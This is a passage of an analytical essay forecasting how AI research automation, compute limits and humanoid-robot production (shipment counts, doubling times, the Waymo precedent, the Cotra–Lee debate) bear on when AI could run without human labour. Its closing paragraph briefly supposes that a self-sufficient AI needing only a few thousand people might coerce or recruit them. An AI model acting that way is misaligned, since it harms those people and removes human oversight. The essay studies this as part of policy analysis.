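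He is right that data ending between 2017 and 2023 can't show the effect of recent AI. But his own date depends on the rapid progress METR has measured on software tasks extending to physical tasks, for which no comparable measurements exist. He also thinks ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle, but control still seems to be the larger obstacle for tidying and folding. Figure's household robots failed almost half of their trials, and they would have to improve extremely quickly to replace a typical worker in four years.

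## The argument that automating cognitive research is enough

Jones and Tonetti took their rate of automation from decades in which people did almost all the research. If AI did the research instead, machines might take over the remaining physical tasks much sooner than the past suggests. This reply to the doubters has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Research on AI happens almost wholly at computers, so AI can take it over without robots.
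2. Once AI does this research, AI improves faster.
3. The stronger AI then speeds up robotics and biology, through better control, simulation, design and choice of experiments.
4. So physical work delays the effects of AI only briefly.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), two researchers at Forethought, make a detailed case for the second and third premises in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and they treat robot control as a problem to be solved with better algorithms and larger AI systems. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI research to be automated before physical work because it involves a narrower range of tasks, people leave far more records of how they do it, and it avoids the difficulties of handling real objects.

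### Research that needs no laboratory

*AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) points out that fields differ greatly in how they test ideas. Drug discovery and chip design need physical tests, but in software almost every stage happens on a computer, so AI can repeat the whole research cycle thousands of times without any physical work. For example, someone testing a new way to train a language model writes the code, trains a small model and checks its score.

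The argument is weaker for other kinds of research. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reviewed 14 tasks that O*NET lists for medical scientists. They judged that only six need only abstract reasoning, and that just one of those six is among the five most important tasks. Erdil had previously expected AI to automate the abstract parts of science early, and he and Barnett add that those parts make up less of a researcher's job than people suppose.

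This objection only slightly weakens the first premise. AI researchers don't prepare tissue samples or handle toxic materials, and some of the tasks that failed the test, such as planning and directing studies, require judgement and persistence more than physical work. The objection matters more for the third premise, because robotics and biology do require physical work.

### When one improvement pays for the next

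A technology can help improve itself without causing a lasting acceleration in its progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the first successful plain-paper photocopier, which Xerox released in 1959. It saved Xerox's researchers some time, which helped them slightly in developing the next copier, but the effect died out almost at once. For AI software, they put the odds of a lasting acceleration at roughly even, because studies of several kinds of software suggest that doubling research effort generally more than doubles performance.

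Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration in AI progress self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that doubling A halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. A higher A makes AI more capable and so better at finding further improvements, but those improvements may also become harder to find. In their analysis, the acceleration sustains itself only if a 1% rise in A raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1% once both effects are counted.

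They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. As a rough benchmark, they assume that research effort at leading AI companies, meaning staff and computing together, has tripled each year, and that A has too. Tripling A adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort without any more people or chips, so each point would have to raise it by roughly 15%.

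Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity has risen by about 9% for each point of improvement in a model's score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies showed no clear benefit to engineers from AI. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for this, though the loops seem to be strengthening.

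The 9% figure is probably too high. It relies on the engineers' own impressions of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would be only 2 to 4% per point. Making engineers more productive also raises research output by a smaller proportion, because research needs more than their labour.

The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect vary widely. The table shows the threshold for four of these estimates, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

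| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Rise in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

On the highest estimate, a 9% rise would be enough. But research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has grown faster without a matching rise in progress, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold is higher. Outsiders can't check this, because AI companies publish almost nothing about how much they spend on running AI for their own research.

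### Signs of the loop in 2026

Some evidence suggests that AI is beginning to help with more than routine coding. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. A model that chooses research directions well could remove a bottleneck that faster coding leaves in place.

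For now, faster coding has made human review of the code the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Anthropic describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest.

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is good evidence for the weak form of the second premise, that AI helps with AI research. It doesn't establish that the acceleration is self-sustaining, which would require the pace to double again without more staff or chips.

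Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes whose compute requirements add up, so that their efficiencies, A₁ and A₂, determine the overall efficiency A by 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If AI can improve only the second process, A can't exceed A₁, however large A₂ becomes. Some improvements are also limited in size. If software uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, using the chip fully would only double the software's efficiency.

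Forecasters disagree about what comes next. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark was forecasting a different event, in which he has a commercial interest, but the gap is still large.

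The reply to the doubters does not depend on a self-sustaining loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that total AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, because AI of a given ability was becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year as models grew more efficient, and the computing power companies had to run it on was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

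Their conservative scenario has no feedback loop, and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year after it matches human effort. That is still about a ten-million-fold rise over a decade. They calculate that making a century of progress in ten years would take about a 600-fold rise in research effort, which they increase to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

That scenario is less conservative than it looks, because it assumes that the computing available to run AI keeps doubling every year even after power shortages have stopped training runs from growing. After a decade, that makes it 1,000 times as large. Without this growth, better algorithms would supply a 10,000-fold rise, which is just enough to meet the requirement. Any margin above that therefore depends on making more chips and generating more power.

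### The shortage of computing power

Even a company with unlimited AI researchers would need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. People and machines have to do the physical work of making those chips, building data centres and connecting the power. In the United States, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

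Erdil and Barnett think a shortage of chips would probably end the software loop early. They cite a study that estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. If σ is the same between researchers and experiments, they expect the loop to die out before software becomes ten times as efficient.

The weak-link formula gives a similar answer. One study found that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If the same share applies to AI research as a whole and σ is 0.7, then with the same chips, unlimited research labour would raise research output only 2.6-fold.

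There is no good estimate of σ for AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu tried to infer it from how the relative prices of labour and computing varied, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

Defenders of the loop can reply that researchers don't need a fixed amount of computing for each discovery. A company with abundant AI labour could spend the equivalent of years of thought on each experiment, try it first on a small model and analyse the results in far more detail. More efficient algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments.

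Small experiments may miss some of the most useful improvements. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. If this pattern is unavoidable, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would eventually run out of improvements they could use. But companies may have developed methods suited to large models because they expected to buy more chips. If they expected no more chips, they would have reason to look for different methods.

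The world's AI computing capacity is still growing, by about 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Better AI also brings in revenue that can pay for more chips, but this second feedback loop is limited by how quickly factories and power plants can be built. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall from chip or energy shortages unlikely because it sees no flattening in AI progress so far. Progress to date is weak evidence about a shortage that might begin several years from now.

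### From better AI to better robots

AI could become much better at AI research without becoming much better at robotics. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI research requires only the narrow ones. They expect progress to accelerate first in work that can be checked quickly and reliably, such as software, games and mathematics, while progress in messier fields could remain slow. Robotics is one of the messier fields because a robot has to act on real objects before anyone can judge how well it did.

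A narrow system might still discover something broadly useful. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning while in use. Such an algorithm could help robotics more than almost any other field. Leju's factory robots, for instance, might need only a small fraction of their 15,000 rounds of grasp training.

Another argument starts from remote work and doesn't depend on such a discovery. People already operate cranes, drones and surgical robots through screens, so an AI able to do every remote job could operate them too. Much other remote work requires some of the same abilities, such as spatial reasoning, predicting what will happen next and learning an unfamiliar job. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a surgical robot that, under human control, can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside, though they note that their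 source is a robotics company's paid advertisement. Engineers would only have to replace the operator to automate such a machine.

This argument is nearly true by definition, which limits what we can predict from it. An AI that couldn't steer a swinging load couldn't do every remote job, but it might do almost all office work. GPT-6 Astra is already uneven in this way. It could plan a cooking task but computed too slowly to carry it out well.

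The remote-work argument also assumes that robot hardware is good enough. If it were, companies could already hire people in low-wage countries to operate robots in high-wage countries, yet such jobs are rare. Awkward controls and slow connections may be part of the reason, and an AI running on the robot could avoid both. But expensive, fragile or clumsy hardware would still be a problem.

An intelligent user can do a lot with a poor hand. Some people farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers that the wearer opens or closes with a cable. The pull of the cable gives wearers some sense of force, which many robot grippers lack. The wearers' skill suggests that today's simple grippers could do much more under a better controller, but not that they could turn a hidden screw inside a crowded cabinet.

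Robot trials offer some support for the third premise. Astra's success on simple simulated tasks shows that general progress in AI can carry over to robot control. People had to write grasping routines for Astra to use one pair of robot hands, but that is programming work, which a better AI might have done itself.

But in Figure's household trials, robots rarely succeeded without the human video, which shows how much they still depend on data. AI could help choose and label such recordings, but people had to film them.

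Simulation could reduce this need. Building a better simulator mostly requires physics and programming, which suit AI. But to make today's simulators reliable for long household tasks, researchers need measurements of how real objects slide, bend and stick. AI could decide which measurements to take, but a person or a robot would have to take them.

Robotics still has a big advantage over biology, because many robot experiments are short and can run side by side. If an AI writes a new controller, about 3,000 attempts without a failure would be good evidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. At three minutes per attempt, one robot would need 150 hours, but 100 robots could finish in an hour and a half. But adding patients can't shorten a trial that measures survival after five years. The third premise is therefore much more plausible for tidying, sorting and folding than for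 new medicines.

### How far thought can replace experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical experiments would slow research down. They reply that AI could reanalyse old data, use simulations and design each experiment very carefully, while businesses bought more equipment and moved people into running experiments. They add that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow fields. This last reply supports their forecast of a century of progress, but it doesn't support the third premise, because a breakthrough in mathematics doesn't by itself make up for slow progress in robotics.

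The calculation also rests on a favourable assumption. It gives cognitive work a weight of 70% in research and physical inputs 30%, and it sets σ between them at 1, which means that enough cognitive work can make up for any shortage of equipment. With physical inputs fixed, an immediate tenfold speed-up then takes only about 3.7 times as much cognitive effort as it would if research needed no physical inputs.

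Lower values of σ give a very different result. The table shows the largest immediate speed-up that unlimited cognitive work could produce if laboratories, machines and physical labour stayed the same. The calculation applies the weak-link formula with the same weights and the same allowance for researchers duplicating one another's work.

| σ between cognitive and physical inputs | Greatest speed-up of research |
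|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2.5 times |
| 0.7 | 8 times |
| 0.8 | 37 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Unless physical inputs also grow, a tenfold speed-up requires σ above about 0.72. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the whole economy, and Erdil and Barnett cite 0.7 for manufacturing, but neither figure is for research. People disagree about how much AI could speed up science largely because they disagree about the value of σ for research.

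In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the possibility that additional researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel. In that case, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort speeds up progress only about 13-fold, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. They concede that on this model "the case no longer seems clear".

A single value of σ also hides differences between fields. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models each field, from cancer treatments to software, using three features. These are the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold research back. (He is not the Charles Jones who wrote with Tonetti.)

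Suppose the tasks in a project are done one after another, so that their times add up. If AI does half the work, the project speeds up less than 2-fold however fast AI becomes, as in Ramani and Wang's two-product economy. If AI does 90% of the work, the project speeds up 5.3-fold when AI is ten times as fast as people and 9.2-fold when it is 100 times as fast. Greater intelligence therefore adds little while AI does only half the work, unless it also lets AI take over or eliminate more tasks.

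Benjamin Jones's model challenges the third premise without refuting it. Someone who expects AI to speed up robotics tenfold has to show that it could do, or make unnecessary, at least 90% of the work, measured by time, in a project like this one. Automated test rigs and better simulators could make that possible in robotics. In drug development, AI would have to shorten human trials.

### Research or ordinary work

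Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will matter most in research. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They credit private and public research with about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth, and the growth of capital with about half. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. They therefore expect most of AI's value to come from doing ordinary jobs across the economy. The extra output would pay for more machines, and businesses would become more productive through practice.

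Research's small share of past growth doesn't show what would happen if AI greatly expanded research. If research contributed ten times as much as it has, or 4 percentage points a year, and everything else stayed the same, productivity would grow by 5.5% a year. That is well above Ramani and Wang's 3% threshold, though growth wouldn't necessarily keep accelerating. Erdil and Barnett agree that using AI only for research would probably add at least a few percentage points to growth, but they think using it for everything would add more.

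Erdil and Barnett challenge the argument more directly by predicting that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully automate research, because research demands such a broad set of skills. By late 2026, AI research seemed to be changing first. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, while in a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI companies also know their own work unusually well, and a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time. But people still direct and review the research, so Erdil and Barnett could still be right that its full automation will come later.

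Erdil and Barnett agree with the doubters that AI research alone is unlikely to be enough. Their alternative, broad automation, includes factories, transport and building sites, so it needs robots as well as software. But they also expect AI to eventually outperform people at nearly all economically valuable work, so their view only partly supports the doubters.

### How much shorter the delay could be

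Even Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought, who defend this argument, think explosive industrial growth would start after the rapid growth in AI capabilities and be slower at first. They estimate that the computing power AI chips provide per dollar doubles about every two years and that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. They guess that robot technology doubles every one to four years.

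Suppose robots had to become eight times as cost-effective before they could replace most manual workers. That would take three doublings, or 3 to 12 years at Davidson and Hadshar's rates. If AI tripled the pace of robotics research, it would take 1 to 4 years. If experiments and data collection limited the speed-up to 1.5 times, it would take 2 to 8 years.

The reply to the doubters is therefore still a reason to expect capable robots sooner than past progress suggests. It doesn't show that they will arrive within months, and it is much weaker for medicine. Robots also have to be manufactured once they are designed. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system soon after training it, but Davidson and Hadshar expect that even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions.

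## How long it takes to go from a working robot to millions

Even if engineers built a robot that could do most manual jobs as well as a person, companies would still have to mass-produce it, cut its price, power and repair it, and get permission to use it. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee guesses that going from a first working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots could double their own number in about a year. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the world now makes tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and reaching 100 million a year would take about eleven doublings, or about eleven years at one doubling a year.

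### How many humanoids companies make now

City News Service gives a forecast of 62,500 Chinese shipments of humanoid robots in 2026. *2026人形机器人产业展望* (任, 郑 and 周, 2026) reported it in the first week of January and credited it to the research firm GGII. Counts of robots actually shipped vary. The table combines figures from *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026), Counterpoint Research (2026) and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (TechRepublic, 2026).

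| Counted by | Shipped, first half of 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | nearly 60,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | over 50,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | – |
| A Chinese industry alliance (Chinese makers only) | over 30,000 | – |

Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matched the third, the year's total would be about 54,000, somewhat below GGII's forecast.

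Going from 54,000 robots a year to 100 million takes 10.9 doublings, and starting from 62,500 takes 10.6, so the disagreement over the counts matters much less than the pace of doubling. Counterpoint expects 2026 shipments to be about three times those of 2025, a doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, output would reach 100 million a year in under seven years.

Market researchers expect growth to slow. IDC forecasts more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030 and Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000, which would mean output doubles every 13 to 15 months. If that continued, output would reach 100 million a year between about 2037 and 2040. But some forecasts have recently been too low. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for Chinese shipments in 2026 from 14,000 to 28,000 and then, in June, to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast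 again* (2026).

Most of these robots don't replace workers. Counterpoint found that over 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or recording training data. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots between them. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from places like theme parks and shops, and Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse use as proof of concept. The figures show that companies can increase production quickly, but not that millions of customers would find a humanoid worth buying as a worker.

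Orders for industrial work are smaller and often conditional. The British company Humanoid plans to place 1,000 to 2,000 robots in the factories of Schaeffler, a German supplier, by 2032, according to Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants*. It will start at two German sites between December 2026 and June 2027. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik hope to deploy up to 1,000 robots over four years. The rollout depends on trials, due to begin in 2027, meeting agreed targets for productivity and safety. For comparison, humanoid makers worldwide were shipping 2,000 robots in less than two weeks in late 2026.

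Chinese plans are larger. UBTECH has raised its 2026 target for its industrial Walker S robots to 5,000, up from 2,000 to 3,000. But City News Service reports that even in China, nobody expects humanoids to take over welding, painting or wiring assembly in car production for at least another eight years.

### Factories, parts, prices and power

In September 2026, UBTECH opened a factory in the Chinese city of Liuzhou with a planned capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year. Some of UBTECH's own robots carry parts between the factory's workstations. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that the factory is meant to finish a robot every ten minutes, though so far only simulations and a brief start-up support that figure. Running day and night at that rate, it could make about 52,600 robots a year, and about 1,900 such factories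 could make 100 million. That would be an enormous expansion, but a conceivable one, since the world already makes around 90 million motor vehicles a year.

Assembly goes quickly because other companies make the parts. A hand whose fingers move by artificial tendons needs 15 or 16 small motors, according to an executive quoted in Global Times' *China's hidden robotics engine* (2026). At two hands per robot, 100 million robots a year would need at least three billion of these motors. Makers of motors for vacuum cleaners, refrigerators and cars have begun to supply them. Robot parts made up only 0.77% of sales at one such company, Jiangsu Leili, in the first half of 2026, but revenue from those parts had more than doubled in a year. Converting existing factories is faster than building new ones, so the early doublings in output may be easier than the later ones.

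Average prices are a poor guide to what a capable robot costs. According to Koetsier, the average humanoid sold for just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, down from about $37,000 a year earlier. But IDC's totals for the whole of 2025, which CGTN (2026) gives as about $440 million for 18,000 robots, work out to only about $24,000 each. The average probably depends heavily on how many small, cheap models companies sell. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* describes a company whose total output rose from 5,000 to 10,000 robots in two weeks, but its robots start at about $3,000 and are meant for homes, shops and schools. Full-size industrial robots cost far more. According to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026), UBTECH earned $118 million from 1,079 of them in 2025, or about $109,000 each.

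Powering the robots is unlikely to be an early limit. If each used 500 watts around the clock, 100 million robots would need 50 gigawatts, or between 1 and 2% of the world's average electricity generation. A billion would need ten times as much, and mining and refining the materials to build them would use more electricity still.

### Two estimates of the doubling time

The robot doubling time is how long robots and the factories that make them would need to double their own number. Davidson and Hadshar estimate it in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI that can control it as well as people control their own bodies.

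One estimate compares the value of America's factories and machines with what they produce in a year. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it takes 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years, to produce its own worth. (Davidson and Hadshar's note prints billions instead of trillions. That must be a slip, because manufacturing would then be about a ten-thousandth of the US economy, when it is really about a tenth.)

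The calculation leaves out human labour, which makes up roughly half the cost of producing new capital, but Davidson and Hadshar think the gain from running factories day and night would more than make up for this. They also guess that very capable AI could run factories better and so cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

The result depends mostly on that last guess, since without it the estimate stays near two years. The gain from night work may also be smaller than assumed, because many steelworks, refineries and chip factories already run around the clock. A robot economy would also have to double the mines and power stations that supply its factories, and these generally need more capital per dollar of output than factories do.

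The simple division also leaves out compounding and wear, which partly cancel. If new machines started producing as soon as they were finished, compounding would shorten the time from 2.1 years to about 1.4. If a tenth of all machines also wore out each year, the time would rise to about 1.8 years.

The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot could work three times as many hours and, under AI control, be twice as productive per hour as the average worker. Its work would be worth $40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

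Davidson and Hadshar point out that this is too fast, because the $100,000 covers only the use of a factory, not the cost of building one. If companies normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years, doubling the robot population every year would mean paying that whole cost in one year. Building a factory in weeks instead of a year or two would also be extremely expensive, if it were possible at all. They therefore lengthen the estimate to one to two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay might make up half the cost of a robot.

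Their rule for factory costs can be written as an equation. Let V be the yearly value of a robot's work, T the doubling time in years, and f the share of the robot's cost that pays for factories and machines:

V × T = $100,000 × (1 − f + 10f/T)

The left side is what a robot earns in one doubling time, and the right side is what a new robot costs, including its share of a new factory. The table gives T in years, not counting any savings on engineers and managers.

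| Yearly value of a robot's work | f = 10% | f = 30% | f = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $240,000 (three shifts, twice average productivity) | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| $120,000 (three shifts, average productivity) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| $40,000 (the same output as one worker) | 3.1 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

The result depends mostly on how much work a robot gets done. Leju's robots take about two and a half times as long as a skilled worker to load parts in the factory where they are used. Three shifts at that speed would be worth about $48,000 a year, which puts them near the bottom row. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate is for robots with much better control, so this comparison doesn't refute it, but it shows how far the estimate is from current practice. Davidson and Hadshar also hold wages at today's level. If robots became plentiful, an hour of manual work would be worth less and each robot would take longer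 to pay for itself, although cheaper labour would also make robots cheaper to build.

Davidson and Hadshar give the humanoid estimate less weight than the manufacturing one. They put the initial doubling time on the order of a year in one place and at "a few years" in another, and the wider range fits their evidence better.

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. This fits International Federation of Robotics figures, cited by Le Fil Robotique, that factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 and had about 4.66 million in use. But that pace depended on how many jobs robots could do profitably, not on how fast companies could make them. Davidson and Hadshar note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years while demand was strong. A two-year doubling time for capable robots therefore has good precedents, but doubling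 every year for a decade would be faster than any of them.

Doublings might also speed up as manufacturers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on studies of other industries, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before robots become half as expensive and so multiply twice as fast. If the cost halved every three doublings, and the first doubling took a year, eleven doublings would take about four and a half years. But the eleventh would take only about five weeks, far less time than anyone now needs to build a factory.

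Davidson and Hadshar think such speeds are possible eventually, because rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. These examples show that physics allows complex things to multiply quickly, but they are little evidence of how fast machines that need steel, magnets and computer chips can multiply. Davidson and Hadshar expect the fastest doublings to come from machines much smaller than humanoids.

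### Batteries, repairs and rare jobs

A robot that works three shifts a day has to be durable. Lee says a prototype runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days, while a human body can work for 10, 20 or 30 years. He argues that nobody could use a robot profitably if a motor in its elbow wore out every week and the robot had to go back to the factory.

Durability affects the number of robots in use as much as production does. At 100 million robots a year, the world would eventually have a billion if each lasted ten years, but only 100 million if each lasted one. There is little public evidence about how long they last. City News Service reports that the time between breakdowns at Leju's factory site meets the required standard, but it doesn't give a figure. Those robots had run for only about 1,000 hours in a year, while three shifts at a normal worker's yearly hours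 would total about 6,000.

If control were solved, this problem would be smaller, because robots could repair each other and change their own batteries. The fleet would still need spare parts and extra robots to cover for broken ones. Lee accepts that AI could get by with robots that broke down every week if it needed only about a thousand, but he doesn't think this would work for a whole economy.

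Buying a robot is harder to justify for the rare jobs in scattered places that Lee describes, such as the last 1% of the work at a Chilean mine. On Davidson and Hadshar's figures, an hour of a robot's work is worth about $40, twice the hourly pay of an average worker. A $100,000 robot that did one hour of such work a week would take 48 years to pay for itself. Even if the robot did the job perfectly, a person who lives nearby and has other work would be cheaper. People could keep many of these jobs long after robots had learned to do them, unless robots became very cheap or could travel between sites.

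### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of a robot going from prototype to wide use. Alphabet's Waymo was founded in 2009, according to Sacra. Lee recalls that about ten years ago its software handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Waymo has offered fully driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

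Once the cars worked, Waymo's service grew quickly, from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling every six or seven months. In February 2026, its co-chief executive described a path to a million a week by the end of the year (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026). But in mid-November the company still put the number at "over half a million", according to FutureSearch, although its cars' weekly mileage had risen by about half since the second quarter.

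The fleet has grown more slowly than the number of rides. Waymo had more than 3,000 cars in December 2025, according to Oh (2026), and about 4,000 in 15 US cities by autumn 2026. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report from unnamed sources that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. The fleet grew by about a third in ten months and would have to grow fivefold in the next fourteen to reach 20,000.

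Some of the obstacles slowing Waymo are unrelated to driving. Its cars still can't serve Los Angeles International Airport, where officials want to wait for a much-delayed train to open. San Diego officials have asked California for more control over where robotaxis operate, and drivers there complain that the cars take up public chargers. The fleet also needs cleaning, charging and maintenance, for which Lyft opened an 80,000-square-foot depot in Nashville. Lyft's finance chief told Reuters that robotaxis would take "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale (Sriram, *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*). One bad incident can also undo years of work. Waymo's rival Cruise began a commercial service in San Francisco in 2022 and took its cars off the streets the next year after its handling of an accident (Fortune, 2024).

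This history is too pessimistic a guide to humanoids in some ways. Waymo spent most of its first 13 years on control, which this comparison assumes is already solved. A car can kill someone when it fails, so it has to be far more reliable than a robot that loads parts behind a fence. A factory owner also doesn't need the agreement of each city or airport to use robots.

In other ways the comparison with Waymo is too optimistic, because Waymo could buy finished cars from an industry that already made tens of millions a year, and roads, garages and mechanics already existed. Humanoid makers still have to build their supply chains and repair networks. The years since 2022 are therefore the most useful comparison. They suggest that makers can go from a working robot to thousands of units within about four years, but they don't show how long it takes to reach millions.

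Lee also draws on Starship, whose wheeled delivery robots carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. He visited them at a university six years before the debate and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has since become much bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't think the hardware needed a breakthrough. He isn't sure what held the robots back, but he suspects a mixture of poor reliability, repair costs and thin profits. Thin profits should matter less for capable humanoids, because a robot that replaced a well-paid worker would earn more than one that delivered lunch.

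### When AI could do without people

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median forecast is 50 years.

Cotra expects companies to automate physical and cognitive work in parallel, and AI to become much more intelligent overall. She thinks poor control limits today's humanoids more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could run the robots that factories already produce. She expects general-purpose robots to take over many tasks at about the same time, as language models did with coding, conversation and essays.

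She also thinks AI might reach self-sufficiency without humanoids. A superintelligent system could direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades. Slow laboratory experiments could delay the biological route too.

Lee expects hands, energy use and repair to remain difficult even if AI becomes very capable. Engineers have built aircraft that outperform birds in many ways, but they can't build one that matches a bird's energy efficiency and lands on a branch. He suspects hands may be similar, since skin, unlike steel, heals after a cut. He also expects specialised machines to remain cheaper than humanoids for most jobs. City News Service reports that a fixed arm can load a part in as little as 10 seconds, while Leju's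 humanoids take at least 35. A factory might automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised machines and pay a person to do the rest, so AI would still need people.

Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate a yearly doubling in production once everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth and falling costs would then be fairly predictable, but he didn't think repair would be. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether the trend has already started. If production doubled every year from about 50,000 in 2026, companies would have made about 100 million humanoids by the end of 2036, enough to meet Lee's lower figure within Cotra's ten years. If robots that qualify don't appear until 2036, the same doublings would take until the late 2040s.

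They also disagree about how much human help the last jobs would need. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map every step of AI production, from mines and power stations to chip factories, and track how that number falls. She thinks this would be more useful to policymakers than the date of complete self-sufficiency, because an AI system that needed only a few thousand people might be able to coerce or recruit them.

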